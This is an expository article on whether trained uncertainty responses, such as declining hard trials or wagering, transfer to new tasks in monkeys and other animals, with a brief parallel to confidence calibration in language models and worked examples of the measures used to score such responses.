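# Transfer of uncertainty responses to new tasks in monkeys and language models

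## What an uncertainty response is and why its transfer matters

An uncertainty response is an action that lets a subject act on doubt about its own answer. The subject may skip a hard problem for a small sure reward, or bet little on an answer it has just given. Psychologists have taught such responses to monkeys, rats and a dolphin, and study them as a form of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Transfer is the use of the response on a task where the subject has never practised it. It matters because a subject that uses the response well on a single task may only have learned which cues in that task predict errors. Since 2022, researchers have asked a similar question about language models, computer programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce text of their own. They ask whether a model's confidence, learned on one topic, still separates its right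 answers from its wrong ones on another.

### The basic design

The subject first learns a primary task, such as picking out a circle of a certain size, in which some trials are easy and others are hard enough to cause errors. It is then given a second response that bears on the first, such as skipping a trial. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton (2009) set four conditions for demonstrating metacognition: a primary behaviour that the experimenter can score, variation in how well the subject performs it, a second observable behaviour, and an explicit check that the second behaviour correlates with performance on the first. None of these conditions refers to feelings or awareness, so an animal that cannot speak can meet them by skipping the problems it would have got wrong, whatever led it to skip them.

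*Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* (Brown, 2015) used a typical decline response. Monkeys saw four circles in the corners of a touchscreen and had to touch the one that was 100 pixels across. At the easiest of five levels, the other three circles were 24 pixels wider or narrower. At the hardest level, all four were identical, so the monkey could only guess. A right choice earned two food pellets, and a wrong one brought a blank screen and a wait. On two-thirds of the trials, a thumbs-down symbol also appeared, and touching it always earned one pellet.

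These payoffs give the animal a reason to be selective. If its chance of being right is p, taking the test earns 2p pellets on average, so it should decline whenever p is below one half, or a somewhat higher threshold since errors also take up time. On the impossible trials p is one quarter, so guessing earns half a pellet on average and declining earns one.

On the remaining third of the trials, which serve as a baseline, the monkeys could not decline the test. If a monkey declines the trials it is likely to get wrong, it should be more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it has to take. Eight of Brown's twelve monkeys learned to decline much more often at the hardest level than at the easiest, and as a group they did better on chosen tests than on forced ones. The other four never learned to use the response sensibly.

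In the wager design, the subject instead answers first and then bets on its answer before learning whether it was right. In the version that Ferrigno et al. (2019) describe, a high bet wins or loses three tokens and a low bet always earns one. If p is the probability that the answer is right, a high bet earns 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3, tokens on average, which is more than one only if p is above two-thirds. Every such scheme implies a confidence threshold above which the subject should take the test or bet high. Nobody can explain the rules to a monkey, so it has to find the threshold by experience. A language model can express confidence as a number, such as P(IK), the probability it gives before answering that it knows the answer. The researcher can then choose the threshold afterwards.

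### What a trained response may rest on

The first experiment with a decline response, published in 1995, shows how hard it is to interpret success on one task. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the experiment. A dolphin named Natua heard a tone and had to press one paddle if it was 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower, down to 1,200 Hz. A third paddle let him skip the trial and move on to an easy one. He could tell tones apart if they differed by at least about 20 Hz, and he used the third paddle most for tones near 2,085 Hz, where he was most likely to make a mistake.

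Natua may have known when he was unsure. He may also simply have learned to press the third paddle for tones close to 2,100 Hz, because those tones had brought him many errors and few rewards. Pitch and difficulty went together throughout the experiment, so the data cannot separate the two explanations. Smith and colleagues object that 2,085 Hz is only about a ninth of a semitone below 2,100 Hz, and that no known auditory system could treat such a tone as a separate class. This is some reason to doubt that Natua heard a distinct "middle tone", but it is a weaker objection to the broader explanation, because a dolphin could learn that sounds around a certain pitch bring few rewards without hearing a sharp boundary.

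Hampton distinguishes between public and private cues. A public cue is a sign of difficulty that an outside observer could also see, such as the similarity of two stimuli or the subject's record with them. Suppose a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. You may confidently say yes based on your general expertise, but your friend could have made the same prediction. If a colleague instead asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it. The success or failure of that attempt is a private cue, an internal signal that only you can use.

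Brown's circle task allows a rough check on which kind of cue the monkeys followed. A monkey with private knowledge of how well it was doing on a particular trial should have done better on chosen tests than on forced ones, even within a single level of difficulty. The monkeys showed no such difference. Their overall advantage on chosen tests came entirely from declining more trials at the hard levels, which an observer could have identified by measuring the stimuli.

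### The argument from transfer

Transfer tests are meant to break the tie between a stimulus and its record of reward. The argument runs as follows.

1. On the training task, the response could be under the control of any cue that went along with errors there, such as a range of tones or a certain look of the screen.
2. The experimenter changes the primary task, say from judging size to judging brightness, and keeps the decline response. The cues specific to the old task are now gone.
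3. Suppose the subject declines the hard trials of the new task straight away, before it has had time to learn when declining pays there. Neither the old cues nor new learning can then explain its choices.
4. Something that the two tasks share must therefore control the response.

An obvious candidate for the shared factor is a state of uncertainty that is the same whether the problem involves size, brightness or memory. Researchers call such a signal domain-general. The argument took on practical importance in 2006, when *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response* (Washburn, Smith and Shields) and *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace) reported immediate transfer.

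However, the argument ends at step 4, and the shared factor may still be public. On many kinds of task, animals tend to respond more slowly when they are about to be wrong. A monkey that has learned to decline after a long hesitation could apply the same rule to circles, brightness and memory, and so could an observer with a stopwatch. Natua also gave visible signs, swimming slowly and waggling his head on difficult tones. Hampton concludes that a change of task does not rule out control by the subject's own visible behaviour.

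A second possibility is that the animal declines without using any cue. When the decline symbol and the test are on the screen together, an animal that knows the answer chooses it at once. An animal that doesn't know has no strong tendency to choose any answer, so it is more likely to end up choosing the decline symbol. Hampton calls this response competition, and it would also look the same on every task. Experimenters can remove it by offering the decline response before or after the test, but only offering it before the test also prevents the animal from using its hesitation over the test as a cue.

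People may also rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge, as Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) point out in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. Evidence that a monkey uses such cues therefore weakens the case that it introspects, but does not by itself show that the monkey differs from humans.

How much a transfer test can show also depends on how much the experimenter changes. In a 2001 study by Hampton, monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then, before a memory test appeared, chose whether to take it. Hampton later left out the picture on some trials and lengthened the wait on others. The monkeys declined the great majority of tests for which they had seen no picture, and they declined more after long waits than after short ones. These results are good evidence that the monkeys were not just responding to particular pictures. But Hampton changed only the conditions within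 one task, so the results leave open whether the signal the monkeys used, perhaps the strength of a memory, would help them judge the size of a circle.

Testing the response on a new task addresses that question, though some new tasks differ more from the original than others. In Brown's size and brightness tasks, the monkey looked for the one shape that differed from three identical others, and on hard trials the difference was small. A monkey could transfer between these tasks by attending to how alike the four shapes look. A memory test removes this cue, because its difficulty depends on what the animal remembers and much less on what is on the screen. Brown therefore moved from perceptual tasks to memory tasks.

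Step 3 requires that the subject has had no time to learn, and researchers apply this requirement more or less strictly. First-session transfer, which is Brown's criterion, means sensible use of the response in the first session that offers it with the new task. A training session with the decline response had 180 trials, 120 of which offered the chance to decline, so a quick learner could learn a good deal in one session. First-trial transfer means sensible use on the first trial, before any feedback on the new task or problem. This rules out learning from that feedback but yields only one observation per animal, unless the experimenter gives many short problems and pools the first trial of each.

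In the monkey work, the "new" task is usually new only in combination with the decline response. Brown's monkeys had to reach 85 percent accuracy on the easiest brightness trials before the thumbs-down symbol appeared, and the tasks in the study by Washburn and colleagues were familiar ones. The animals had already learned which stimuli brought little reward, but not what declining would bring. Sensible use of the decline response in the first session is therefore still informative, but it is not a response to wholly unknown material.

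### Scoring the response

To compare tasks, researchers need a numerical measure of how closely a subject's bets or declines follow its accuracy. For example, a monkey might complete 100 trials in the wager design, betting high on 45 of its 60 correct answers and 12 of its 40 wrong answers.

| | High bet | Low bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

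With the token payoffs described above, this monkey earns 142 tokens. It would have earned 100 by always betting low and 60 by always betting high, so its bets carry useful information.

The phi correlation is the ordinary correlation between accuracy and bet when each is coded as 0 or 1. For a table like this one, it equals the product of the two "sensible" cells minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals. Here phi is (45 × 28 − 15 × 12) / √(60 × 40 × 57 × 43) = 1,080 / 2,425, or about 0.45. A phi of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

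The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example, 75 percent of correct answers have a high bet and 70 percent of wrong answers have a low bet. The correct answer therefore has the higher bet with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525. The two bets are equal with probability 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.40, and half of that, 0.20, is added to 0.525. The AUROC is 0.725, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

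Phi can change even when the AUROC does not. Suppose the monkey moves to an easier task, gets 80 trials right and 20 wrong, and still bets high on 75 percent of its correct answers and 30 percent of its errors. The AUROC is again 0.725, but phi drops to 0.38. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that phi also shifts with a subject's overall willingness to bet high. They recommend measures free of this bias, such as the AUROC computed from graded ratings.

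The AUROC tends to fall as a task gets harder, even if the subject monitors itself as well as before. This is because more of the correct answers on a harder task are lucky, and the subject has no way to tell lucky answers from errors. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large sets of human data and found that many depend strongly on task performance. A lower AUROC on a new task is therefore weak evidence of failed transfer unless the two tasks are about equally difficult.

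### Two ways for transfer to fail

A confidence signal can fail on a new task because it no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones, or because the old threshold no longer fits even though the ranking holds. Suppose a language model's confidence in trivia answers lies between 0.7 and 0.9 when it is right and between 0.4 and 0.6 when it is wrong. A threshold of 0.65 separates the two perfectly. Suppose also that its confidence in legal answers lies between 0.4 and 0.6 when it is right and between 0.1 and 0.3 when it is wrong. The ranking is still perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but every answer is now below 0.65, so a system that uses the old threshold will decline every question. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 fixes this. If the model's confidence in legal answers instead lay between 0.4 and 0.6 whether it was right or wrong, the AUROC would be about 0.5 and no threshold would help.

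A researcher can look at a language model's scores to see whether the signal or the threshold has failed, but can see only a monkey's choices. In Brown's first transfer test, from size to brightness, two of the eight monkeys declined every trial on which they could. They may have had a working sense of difficulty but a threshold far too cautious for an unfamiliar task, or they may have had no usable signal at all. In either case, the "high" column in a table of bets is empty, so AUROC is 0.5 and phi is undefined. Brown rightly calls the result uninterpretable. With further sessions, the monkeys might adjust their thresholds and show that they can rank trials by difficulty, but by then they would have had feedback on the new task, which weakens the argument from transfer.

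Whether a threshold carries over to a new task is closely related to calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers. If "70 percent sure" means right 70 percent of the time on every task, then a threshold of two-thirds is correct for the token game on every task. Researchers usually summarize a language model's calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For example, if a model gives 50 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 70 percent of them right, and gives another 50 at 60 percent confidence and gets half of them right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.15.

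Calibration is distinct from resolution, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the average confidence. A subject that says "60 percent" every time and is right on 60 percent of trials has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Fleming and Lau describe a person who is also right 60 percent of the time but assigns 90 percent to every correct answer and 80 percent to every error. Her AUROC is 1, but her ECE is 0.38, of which 0.32 comes from the errors. In the token game, her confidence would exceed the two-thirds threshold on every trial, so she would always bet high and earn 60 tokens per hundred trials. Always betting low would earn her 100.

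## The first reports of immediate transfer in monkeys, 2006 to 2007

By 2006 psychologists had seen rhesus monkeys decline hard trials sensibly on quite different tasks, but mostly one task at a time. *Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) describes two of these studies. In one, from 1997, monkeys judged whether two rectangles filled with lit pixels were equally dense. They declined most often near the boundary between "same" and "different", and their pattern of choices correlated at 0.98 with the pattern from six people who did the same task. In the other, from 1998, monkeys saw a list of items and judged whether a further item had been on it. They declined when their memory of the item was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. These results suggest that monkeys can learn to decline on many kinds of problem, but learning a separate rule from scratch for each task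 would explain them just as well.

Two teams then tested whether monkeys that had learned an uncertainty response on some tasks could use it immediately on a new one. Washburn, Smith and Shields published their results in April 2006. Kornell, Son and Terrace released theirs as a working paper the same month and published them in *Psychological Science* in January 2007. The first team let monkeys skip a trial, and the second let them bet on an answer they had just given.

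### Declining when the answer cannot be known

In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, Washburn, Smith and Shields reported on four monkeys that already knew how to use the uncertain response. With no additional training, the team offered the response in two tasks that the monkeys also knew but had never done with that response available.

One task was mirror-image matching to sample, in which a monkey sees a figure and then has to pick the option that corresponds to it. Mirror images make this hard because they have the same parts and differ only in left and right.

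The other task, two-choice discrimination learning, gives the experimenter unusually good control over what the monkey can know. The monkey sees two new objects, one of which the experimenter has arbitrarily chosen to bring a reward, and the same pair comes back for several trials. On the first trial, nothing about the objects shows which is the right one, so any animal will be right about half the time. If the chosen object brings food, it is the right one, and if it doesn't, the other one is. A monkey that understands the task can therefore go from 50 percent correct on the first trial to nearly 100 percent on the second.

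Monkeys do come to understand it. In an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949, monkeys worked through 344 such problems. They were right on the second trial 52 percent of the time in the first eight problems, hardly better than guessing, and more than 90 percent of the time in the last 112. *Neurons in the monkey frontopolar cortex encode learning stage and goal* (2024) reported a similar result in two monkeys, which scored 53 and 49 percent the first time they saw a new problem and 89 and 85 percent the second time.

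This structure removes one problem with the dolphin experiment, in which pitch and difficulty always varied together. In the two-choice task, the same two objects appear on the first and fifth trials, so a monkey that declines the first trial and answers the fifth cannot be reacting only to how the objects look.

All four monkeys carried the response over to the two tasks. They were significantly less likely to use it on trials where they might know the answer, which in the two-choice task were the trials after the first. Washburn and colleagues concluded that monkeys, like people, can "know when they do not know", and can learn a symbol that expresses their doubt on more than one kind of task.

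An observer who had watched the session could have made most of the same choices, though, by declining whenever a pair of objects was new. That rule would separate the unknowable trials from the rest. The monkeys cannot have already learned it, since the team had never rewarded them for following it. But they may have learned a more general rule, such as declining after a long hesitation. Monkeys also hesitate on first trials. In the 2024 experiment, both monkeys were slower to choose when a problem was new.

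Response competition, in which an animal declines only because no answer attracts it, fits the result at least as well. In this kind of design, the uncertain response is one more option alongside the answers. When a new pair appears, the monkey has not learned to prefer either object, so it tends to choose the decline symbol, which has led to rewards on other tasks. After a few trials, it strongly prefers the rewarded object and touches that instead. Such an animal would decline mainly on first trials, starting in the first session, without using any signal of its own uncertainty.

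Declining may not have been the better choice on first trials. If skipping a trial teaches the monkey nothing about the pair, it will be just as ignorant the next time the pair appears. To get the most food over a whole problem, it should then guess at once and use what it learns. If that was the case here, heavy declining on first trials looks like a habit from the earlier tasks rather than a quick adjustment to the rewards of the new one. That would be evidence for transfer, but it would not show what kind of habit the monkeys had transferred.

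It also mattered that the monkeys knew both tasks. A monkey that has not yet learned what counts as a right answer is uncertain on every trial, and if it declines them all, the experimenter cannot learn whether it can tell one trial from another. But the monkeys also knew from earlier problems that they would be rewarded half the time on new pairs and nearly always on old pairs. They could have declined first trials because they expected less reward. As long as every right answer earns the same reward, a monkey that is less sure of its answer also expects less reward. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need unequal rewards, for example a problem whose answer the monkey knows well but which earns almost nothing.

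### Betting on a remembered picture

Kornell, Son and Terrace wanted a response closer to a statement of confidence, so they had monkeys bet on their answers. They took the idea from children, who often make pretend bets to insist that they know an answer. Two male rhesus monkeys needed extensive training to learn to bet on their perceptual judgments. Before the memory test, they had practised betting on line length, the number of items in a display and the size of circles.

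Kornell and colleagues reported that the skill carried over immediately to a new perceptual task and then, in a bigger step, to a test of working memory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys’ Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants*, a news release on the study, each trial of the memory test began with six photographs that the monkey had never seen, shown one at a time. Then nine photographs appeared together, one from the six and eight new ones, and the monkey had to touch the one it had seen before. Before finding out whether it was right, the monkey chose between two icons with the payoffs already described, three tokens won or lost for the high-risk icon and one token for certain for the low-risk icon. Once it had collected enough tokens, it could exchange them for food.

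In the line, number and circle tasks, everything that made a trial hard was on the screen when the monkey answered. In the photograph task, the difficulty depended mostly on whether the monkey remembered one of six pictures, which an observer could not tell from the nine choices. The photographs were also new on every trial, so the monkey could not have learned to associate any of them with reward or error. According to Smith and colleagues, earlier memory experiments by Hampton and by Smith's group guarded against this by instead reusing a small set of pictures, each of which served as the right answer and as a wrong one equally often.

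Some public cues still remain. Monkeys, like people, tend to remember the last items of a list best, so an observer who tracked the order could have predicted some errors. Slow answers could also have indicated errors.

From the first day of the memory task, the monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones. The news release describes the correlation between bet size and correctness as "strong", and in it Terrace argues that the bets are "clear evidence of their ability to engage in meta-cognition". Kornell and colleagues concluded that monkeys, like humans, can monitor what they know and transfer that ability within and between kinds of task. In a second experiment, monkeys asked for hints on sequences they had not yet learned, which Kornell and colleagues took as evidence that the animals can also act to fill gaps in their knowledge.

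### The two-thirds threshold

Compared with taking the sure token, a high bet leaves the monkey with two more tokens if it is right and four fewer if it is wrong. The bet is therefore better on average only if p, the probability that the answer is right, exceeds 2/3. This is the same threshold again, and it applies to every task, however many options there are. With more options, a pure guess falls further below the threshold. A monkey that guesses among nine photographs is right one time in nine and loses an average of two and a third tokens on a high bet. A monkey that guesses between two lines breaks even on average with a high bet, which is one token less than the sure option gives.

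Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 90 of 180 trials, guesses on the other 90, and always knows which it is doing. Ten of its guesses will be right by chance. If it bets high when it remembers and low when it guesses, it earns 270 + 90 = 360 tokens. A monkey with the same memory that always bet low would earn 180. One that always bet high would earn only 60, because it would win 300 tokens on its 100 correct answers and lose 240 on its 80 errors.

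This ideal monkey's phi correlation between bets and accuracy is 0.89 rather than 1, because its ten lucky guesses are correct answers with low bets. With two photographs to choose from instead of nine, 45 of its guesses would be correct and phi would drop to 0.58, although the monkey would judge just as well whether it knew the answer. A difference in phi between two tasks with different numbers of options can therefore come more from luck than from whether a monkey's betting skill has transferred.

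The monkeys' threshold for betting high need not have been exactly two-thirds. That figure assumes that an animal cares only about its average number of tokens, and a monkey may mind losing three tokens more than it likes winning three. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a high bet is worthwhile only when 3p − 6(1 − p) > 1, and the threshold rises to 7/9, or about 78 percent. A monkey with that threshold would look cautious, with too many low bets after right answers, but its high bets would still fall mostly on right answers. The experiment tested for that pattern more than for an exact threshold.

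### What a bet placed after the answer gains

Subias and colleagues note that most studies offer the option to escape at the same time as the memory or discrimination test. In the wagering task, the monkey bets only after touching one of the nine photographs, so the photographs can't compete with the bet. Even if every photograph attracts it only weakly, it still touches one before betting. The same two betting icons then appear on every trial, whatever the photographs were, so if the monkey's bets follow its accuracy, something must have carried over from answering to betting. Ferrigno et al. describe separating the answer from the bet as the purpose of the design.

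That "something" could still be the vigour or speed of the touch. A monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer when judging line lengths could keep doing so with photographs. The wager thus closes only one of the two gaps in the study by Washburn and colleagues.

A second advantage of the wager is that the monkey answers every trial, so the experimenter can directly compare its confidence with the outcome each time. When a monkey skips a trial, nobody finds out whether it would have been wrong, so experimenters who use the decline response need trials without it for comparison. The wager resembles the standard way of studying confidence in people, who answer a question and then say how sure they are. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, which used a version of the task with human volunteers, treats the two procedures as equivalent in many respects. However, the wager measures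 how well a subject acts on its confidence, while the human procedure measures how accurately a person reports it.

Smith and colleagues also object that Kornell's monkeys earned a token every time they chose the low-risk icon, which may have made it attractive regardless of what the animals knew. This somewhat weakens the evidence from how often a monkey bets low. It matters much less for the correlation between bets and accuracy, because a monkey drawn to the icon only by its guaranteed token would choose it as often after right answers as after wrong ones. To explain the correlation, a critic has to add a cue that differs between right and wrong answers, and hesitation is again the obvious candidate.

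### How immediate the transfer was

Both teams used the word "immediately", but they meant different things by it. Kornell and colleagues showed first-session transfer. Their evidence comes from a first day of testing, during which the monkey learned the result of each bet and so had some chance to adjust. It could not have learned anything about particular photographs, because none was repeated. But it could have learned that high bets were losing too often in the new task and moved its threshold, or found out which of its existing cues still worked.

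The study by Washburn and colleagues comes closer to first-trial transfer, because the two-choice task has a new first trial in every problem. A monkey that declines that trial has had no feedback on that pair of objects, but it has had feedback on earlier pairs in the same session. After a dozen problems, it could have noticed that it made errors far more often on first trials than on later ones and that it lost little by skipping them. Only the opening problems are free of this kind of learning, and they supply only a few observations per monkey.

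In a separate experiment from 2006, described by Smith and colleagues, two monkeys judged whether patches of pixels were sparse or dense, with no feedback after each trial. At the end of a block, they received all the rewards for right answers and then all the penalty waits for errors, so they could not match any reward to any patch. One monkey still declined trials adaptively. He continued to do so in new versions of the task with other densities, where he had met hard trials only under this delayed and rearranged feedback.

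At one point he declined two densities equally often, although he was right on 95 percent of the trials he tried at one and 24 percent at the other. Smith and colleagues count this against the idea that he declined whatever had brought him few rewards, and it is strong evidence against it. It also shows a limit to his self-knowledge. Guessing would have made him right half the time, so at 24 percent he was usually putting those patches in the wrong class, yet he skipped them no more often than patches he nearly always got right. The experiment also moved him only from one sparse-dense task to another, a much smaller change than going from circles to remembered photographs.

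The transfer was called immediate, but it also followed a lot of training. Kornell's monkeys needed extensive practice before they bet sensibly, whereas people rarely need any in the laboratory, though children get plenty from adults who ask them whether they are sure. By the time the monkeys saw the photographs, they had already adapted their betting to several judgments. Harlow's monkeys became quick at new problems only after working through hundreds of others, which suggests that practice on a series of tasks can teach an animal something general that it did not have at the start. Kornell's monkeys may likewise have done well on the fourth task because of the three before it. If so, they still ended up with a skill that was not tied to one task, but the experiment does not show that they had a single general sense of uncertainty before the training.

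Hampton (2019) cites both studies, along with later ones, for the claim that monkeys that acquire a metacognitive skill in one domain can generalize it "at least weakly" to others. The qualification suits the evidence from 2006 and 2007, partly because there were so few animals. If only half of all trained monkeys could transfer a response, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four in the first study succeeded, and a one in four chance that both in the second did. The animals were also selected, since only monkeys that learn to decline or to bet can enter a transfer test, and four of Brown's twelve monkeys later failed at that earlier stage. Two monkeys are enough to show that some rhesus monkeys can bet sensibly on their memory on the first day. Larger groups were needed to find out how common the ability is and how much it depends on training. Other researchers soon reused the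 wager.

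## The dispute over what transfer shows, 2008 to 2014

Critics soon questioned whether immediate transfer showed self-monitoring, relying partly on work by the researchers they were criticizing. In 2008 J. David Smith, who had led the dolphin study, and his colleagues published a formal model of an animal that declines hard trials without any access to its own uncertainty. In the model, every stimulus gives each answer a strength, which is greatest for stimuli that have earned a reward with that answer and fades for stimuli that resemble them less. The decline response has the same modest strength for every stimulus because it always brings the same result. The simulated animal makes whichever response is strongest, so it declines near the boundary between two answers, where both are weak. Smith's group concluded that such a model explains some of the animal findings but not others. Over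 the next six years, the two sides argued about whether the model could explain transfer.

### Declining without a sense of doubt

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, in *Metacognition in animals* (2009), presented a more general version, the Behavioral Economic Model. It assumes that an animal perceives stimuli noisily and gives whichever response has brought the most reward for what it perceives. They fitted the model to an experiment in which Foote and Crystal (2007) taught rats to judge whether a stimulus lasted less or more than four seconds. A right answer earned a full reward, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining to answer always earned half.

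Suppose a stimulus seems to the rat to last a time x. The expected payoff of answering "short" is P(short | x) × A, where A is the full reward and P(short | x) is the probability that the stimulus was short, given how long it seemed. The expected payoff of answering "long" is P(long | x) × A. Near four seconds both probabilities are close to one half, so either answer is worth about half a reward, the same as declining. The better answer is never worth less than half a reward, so a rat that only wanted the most food on average would have no reason to decline.

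Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore add risk aversion, a preference for a sure reward over a gamble with the same average payoff, by raising each reward to a power c below 1. Their best fit to the rats has c = 0.46. Half a reward is then worth 0.5^0.46 of a full one, or about 73 percent, so the simulated rat declines whenever its better answer has less than a 73 percent chance of being right.

This simulated rat meets the two usual criteria for metacognition. It declines more often as the task gets harder, and it is more accurate on tests it chooses than on tests it has to take. It does better than the real rats, which were more accurate on chosen tests only at the hardest durations. Jozefowiez and colleagues write that Occam's razor "almost compels" the conclusion that animals lack metacognition.

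That conclusion depends on what one calls the quantity inside the model. The expected payoff of the better answer rises and falls with the chance that the answer is right, so an animal that tracks this payoff is tracking something very like confidence. In *Focusing the uncertainty about nonhuman metacognition*, Hampton asked whether such models refute the claim that animals have metacognition or explain how some metacognition works in both people and animals, a question the models alone cannot settle.

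### How far reward history reaches across tasks

The model easily explains transfer when the new task uses the same dimension as the old one. If a monkey has learned the value of declining for one range of tones, it can compare that value with the payoffs of the answers in another range. Jozefowiez and colleagues add that the model might also explain transfer to a new dimension, such as from size to brightness, if learning on one dimension spreads to the other.

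They give the 2006 study by Washburn and colleagues as an example of transfer that the model can explain. This is doubtful for the two-choice task, in which a monkey declined new pairs of objects and answered familiar ones. A trial in that task was hard because the pair was new, not because of where it fell on a scale of size or pitch. The model can explain the result only if the value of declining carries over to a quite different kind of stimulus, and a transfer test is meant to find out whether it does.

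Jozefowiez and colleagues concede that the model may not easily explain Kornell's 2007 study, in which monkeys transferred their betting from tasks with lines and circles to a memory task with photographs. Lines and circles share no obvious dimension with remembered photographs.

The sceptics could close this gap by proposing that the monkey bet according to how long it took to answer. Photographs produce quick and slow answers too, so what the monkey had learned about payoffs would apply to them immediately. Kornell's data fit this account, since Hampton notes that slow answers in the study went with both errors and small bets. But finding one picture among nine probably takes longer than comparing two lines, so a monkey with a fixed cut-off in seconds would bet low too often on the photographs. The account must therefore also assume that the monkey judged whether an answer was slow for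 that task, which it could do only after some experience with the task.

Memory tasks caused a different problem for the model of Jozefowiez and colleagues. In Hampton's 2001 study, monkeys declined more often after longer waits, but when the model was applied to a task of this type, simulated declining first rose with the wait and then fell. The model produced the right pattern when the simulated animal could use the length of the wait as a second cue. Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that Hampton's monkeys had long practice with two waiting times and could have extended what they learned to others. When the waits varied, one of the two monkeys was no more accurate on chosen than on forced tests, which fits the idea that it was simply declining after long waits.

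However, the length of the wait cannot explain why the monkeys declined most tests for which Hampton had shown no picture, because those trials were otherwise normal. Hampton also asked how a model based on competition between responses would work when the animal chooses before the test appears. A modeller could have the animal compare the value of declining with the value of taking the test, judged from what it now remembers. But that animal would be using the state of its own memory to decide, which is what Hampton says his monkeys did.

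Jozefowiez and colleagues also argue more generally that a model's failure to explain a result counts only against that model, since another model without metacognition may explain it. Inferring metacognition from the failure would be an argument from ignorance, which they compare to inferring intelligent design from a gap in evolutionary theory. They would accept metacognition if someone wrote a model of it that fitted the data better than its rivals.

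Asking for such a model is fair, but the demand applies to the sceptics too. Their account already uses the perceived stimulus and the length of the wait, and it would need to add response time to explain Kornell's bets and novelty to explain Washburn's new pairs. If a modeller picks the dimension after seeing each result, the model no longer predicts which transfers will succeed.

### Which mechanisms survive a change of task

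Hampton's 2009 review separates four mechanisms that could make an animal decline trials or place bets sensibly. The question for transfer is whether each would still work after the task changes.

Under the environmental-cue explanation, the animal has learned that certain sights, sounds or waiting times bring few rewards. Most of these cues disappear when the task changes. Hampton suggests a test with the dolphin that had to tell a 2,100 Hz tone from lower ones. The experimenter could change the tones so that the dolphin had to tell 3,100 Hz from tones of 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. If it had learned to avoid a particular range of tones, it would have to learn again which ones to avoid, while a dolphin with a general response would decline the difficult tones immediately. A few environmental cues aren't tied to any task, though. Hampton mentions itches and noises in the room, which may distract an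 animal and so predict errors on whatever it is doing.

In the behavioural-cue explanation, the animal reacts to something it does itself, such as hesitating or looking back and forth between the choices. This reaction would transfer to a new task.

In the response competition account, an animal declines because no answer attracts it strongly. This behavior would also transfer to a new task, as long as the task shows the answers and the decline option together.

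In introspection, the animal responds to a private state, and whether its uncertainty response transfers to a new task depends on what that state is. Hampton describes three ways a monkey might check its memory. It might detect only that some memory is present, judge how vivid a retrieved image is, or try to recall the moment when it saw the picture. All three are private, but they concern only memory, so a monkey that used them could still fail a transfer test from memory to perception.

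Transfer to a new task is good evidence against most environmental cues, but weak evidence against behavioural cues and response competition. Kornell's monkeys bet after answering, which also rules out response competition. Hampton's remaining objection is that the monkeys could have used their response time as a cue, because the link between slow answers and difficult trials "is likely maintained across tasks".

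Researchers can test for the use of hesitation in other ways. In the 1998 memory experiment by Smith's group, two monkeys, Abel and Baker, both declined most often when the test item had not been on the list. This made sense for Abel, who did poorly on those trials, but Baker did well on them. Hampton suggested checking their response times. If Baker was slow on trials that he nearly always got right, this would suggest that he declined because of slowness rather than doubt. In much later work that Subias and colleagues summarize, monkeys didn't use reaction time as a cue for their confidence unless the researchers disrupted part of their prefrontal cortex. This suggests that a monkey can use its own slowness but does not always do so.

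### The case for a general signal

The defenders of animal metacognition held that reward could not explain some of the existing results. Kornell, Schwartz and Son argued in a 2009 commentary, *What monkeys can tell us about metacognition and mindreading*, that Kornell's monkeys had learned a general response, because their bets worked on new tasks without new training. In the same year Smith and colleagues objected to using "stimulus" for anything an animal responds to, since this would make even conscious human doubt a case of stimulus control. They wrote that if an animal reported uncertainty about whether a proof of God's existence was circular, nobody would explain the report as stimulus control.

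The example shows that the animal's main judgement would be sophisticated, but a difficult primary task does not guarantee sophisticated self-monitoring. An animal that was slow to judge the proof could still decline because it was slow.

Smith and colleagues had a stronger argument from experiments that did not reward declining, whereas Kornell's had rewarded low bets. In 2006 Beran and colleagues gave two rhesus monkeys an uncertain response that only moved them on to the next trial. The monkeys judged whether an array had more or fewer dots than a central number. The team never showed this number and changed it between sessions, within a range of three to seven. The monkeys declined most often when the number of dots was next to the central number. Five dots would be hard to judge when the central number was four and easier when it was seven, so a monkey could not do well by always declining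 certain numbers.

The sceptics thought that this effort to avoid rewards missed the point. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, imagine a quiz show in which a contestant can win $1,000 for naming which of two football clubs, Manchester United or Chelsea, won a title. A wrong answer costs nothing, so a contestant who knows they have no idea should still guess. Even an animal that judged its own knowledge perfectly would not decline to answer unless declining brought some benefit, so every experiment must reward declining, if only with the time saved by avoiding a penalty. For them, the question is what information the animal uses to decide. Hampton agreed, adding that rewards are the only way to give instructions to an animal that doesn't speak.

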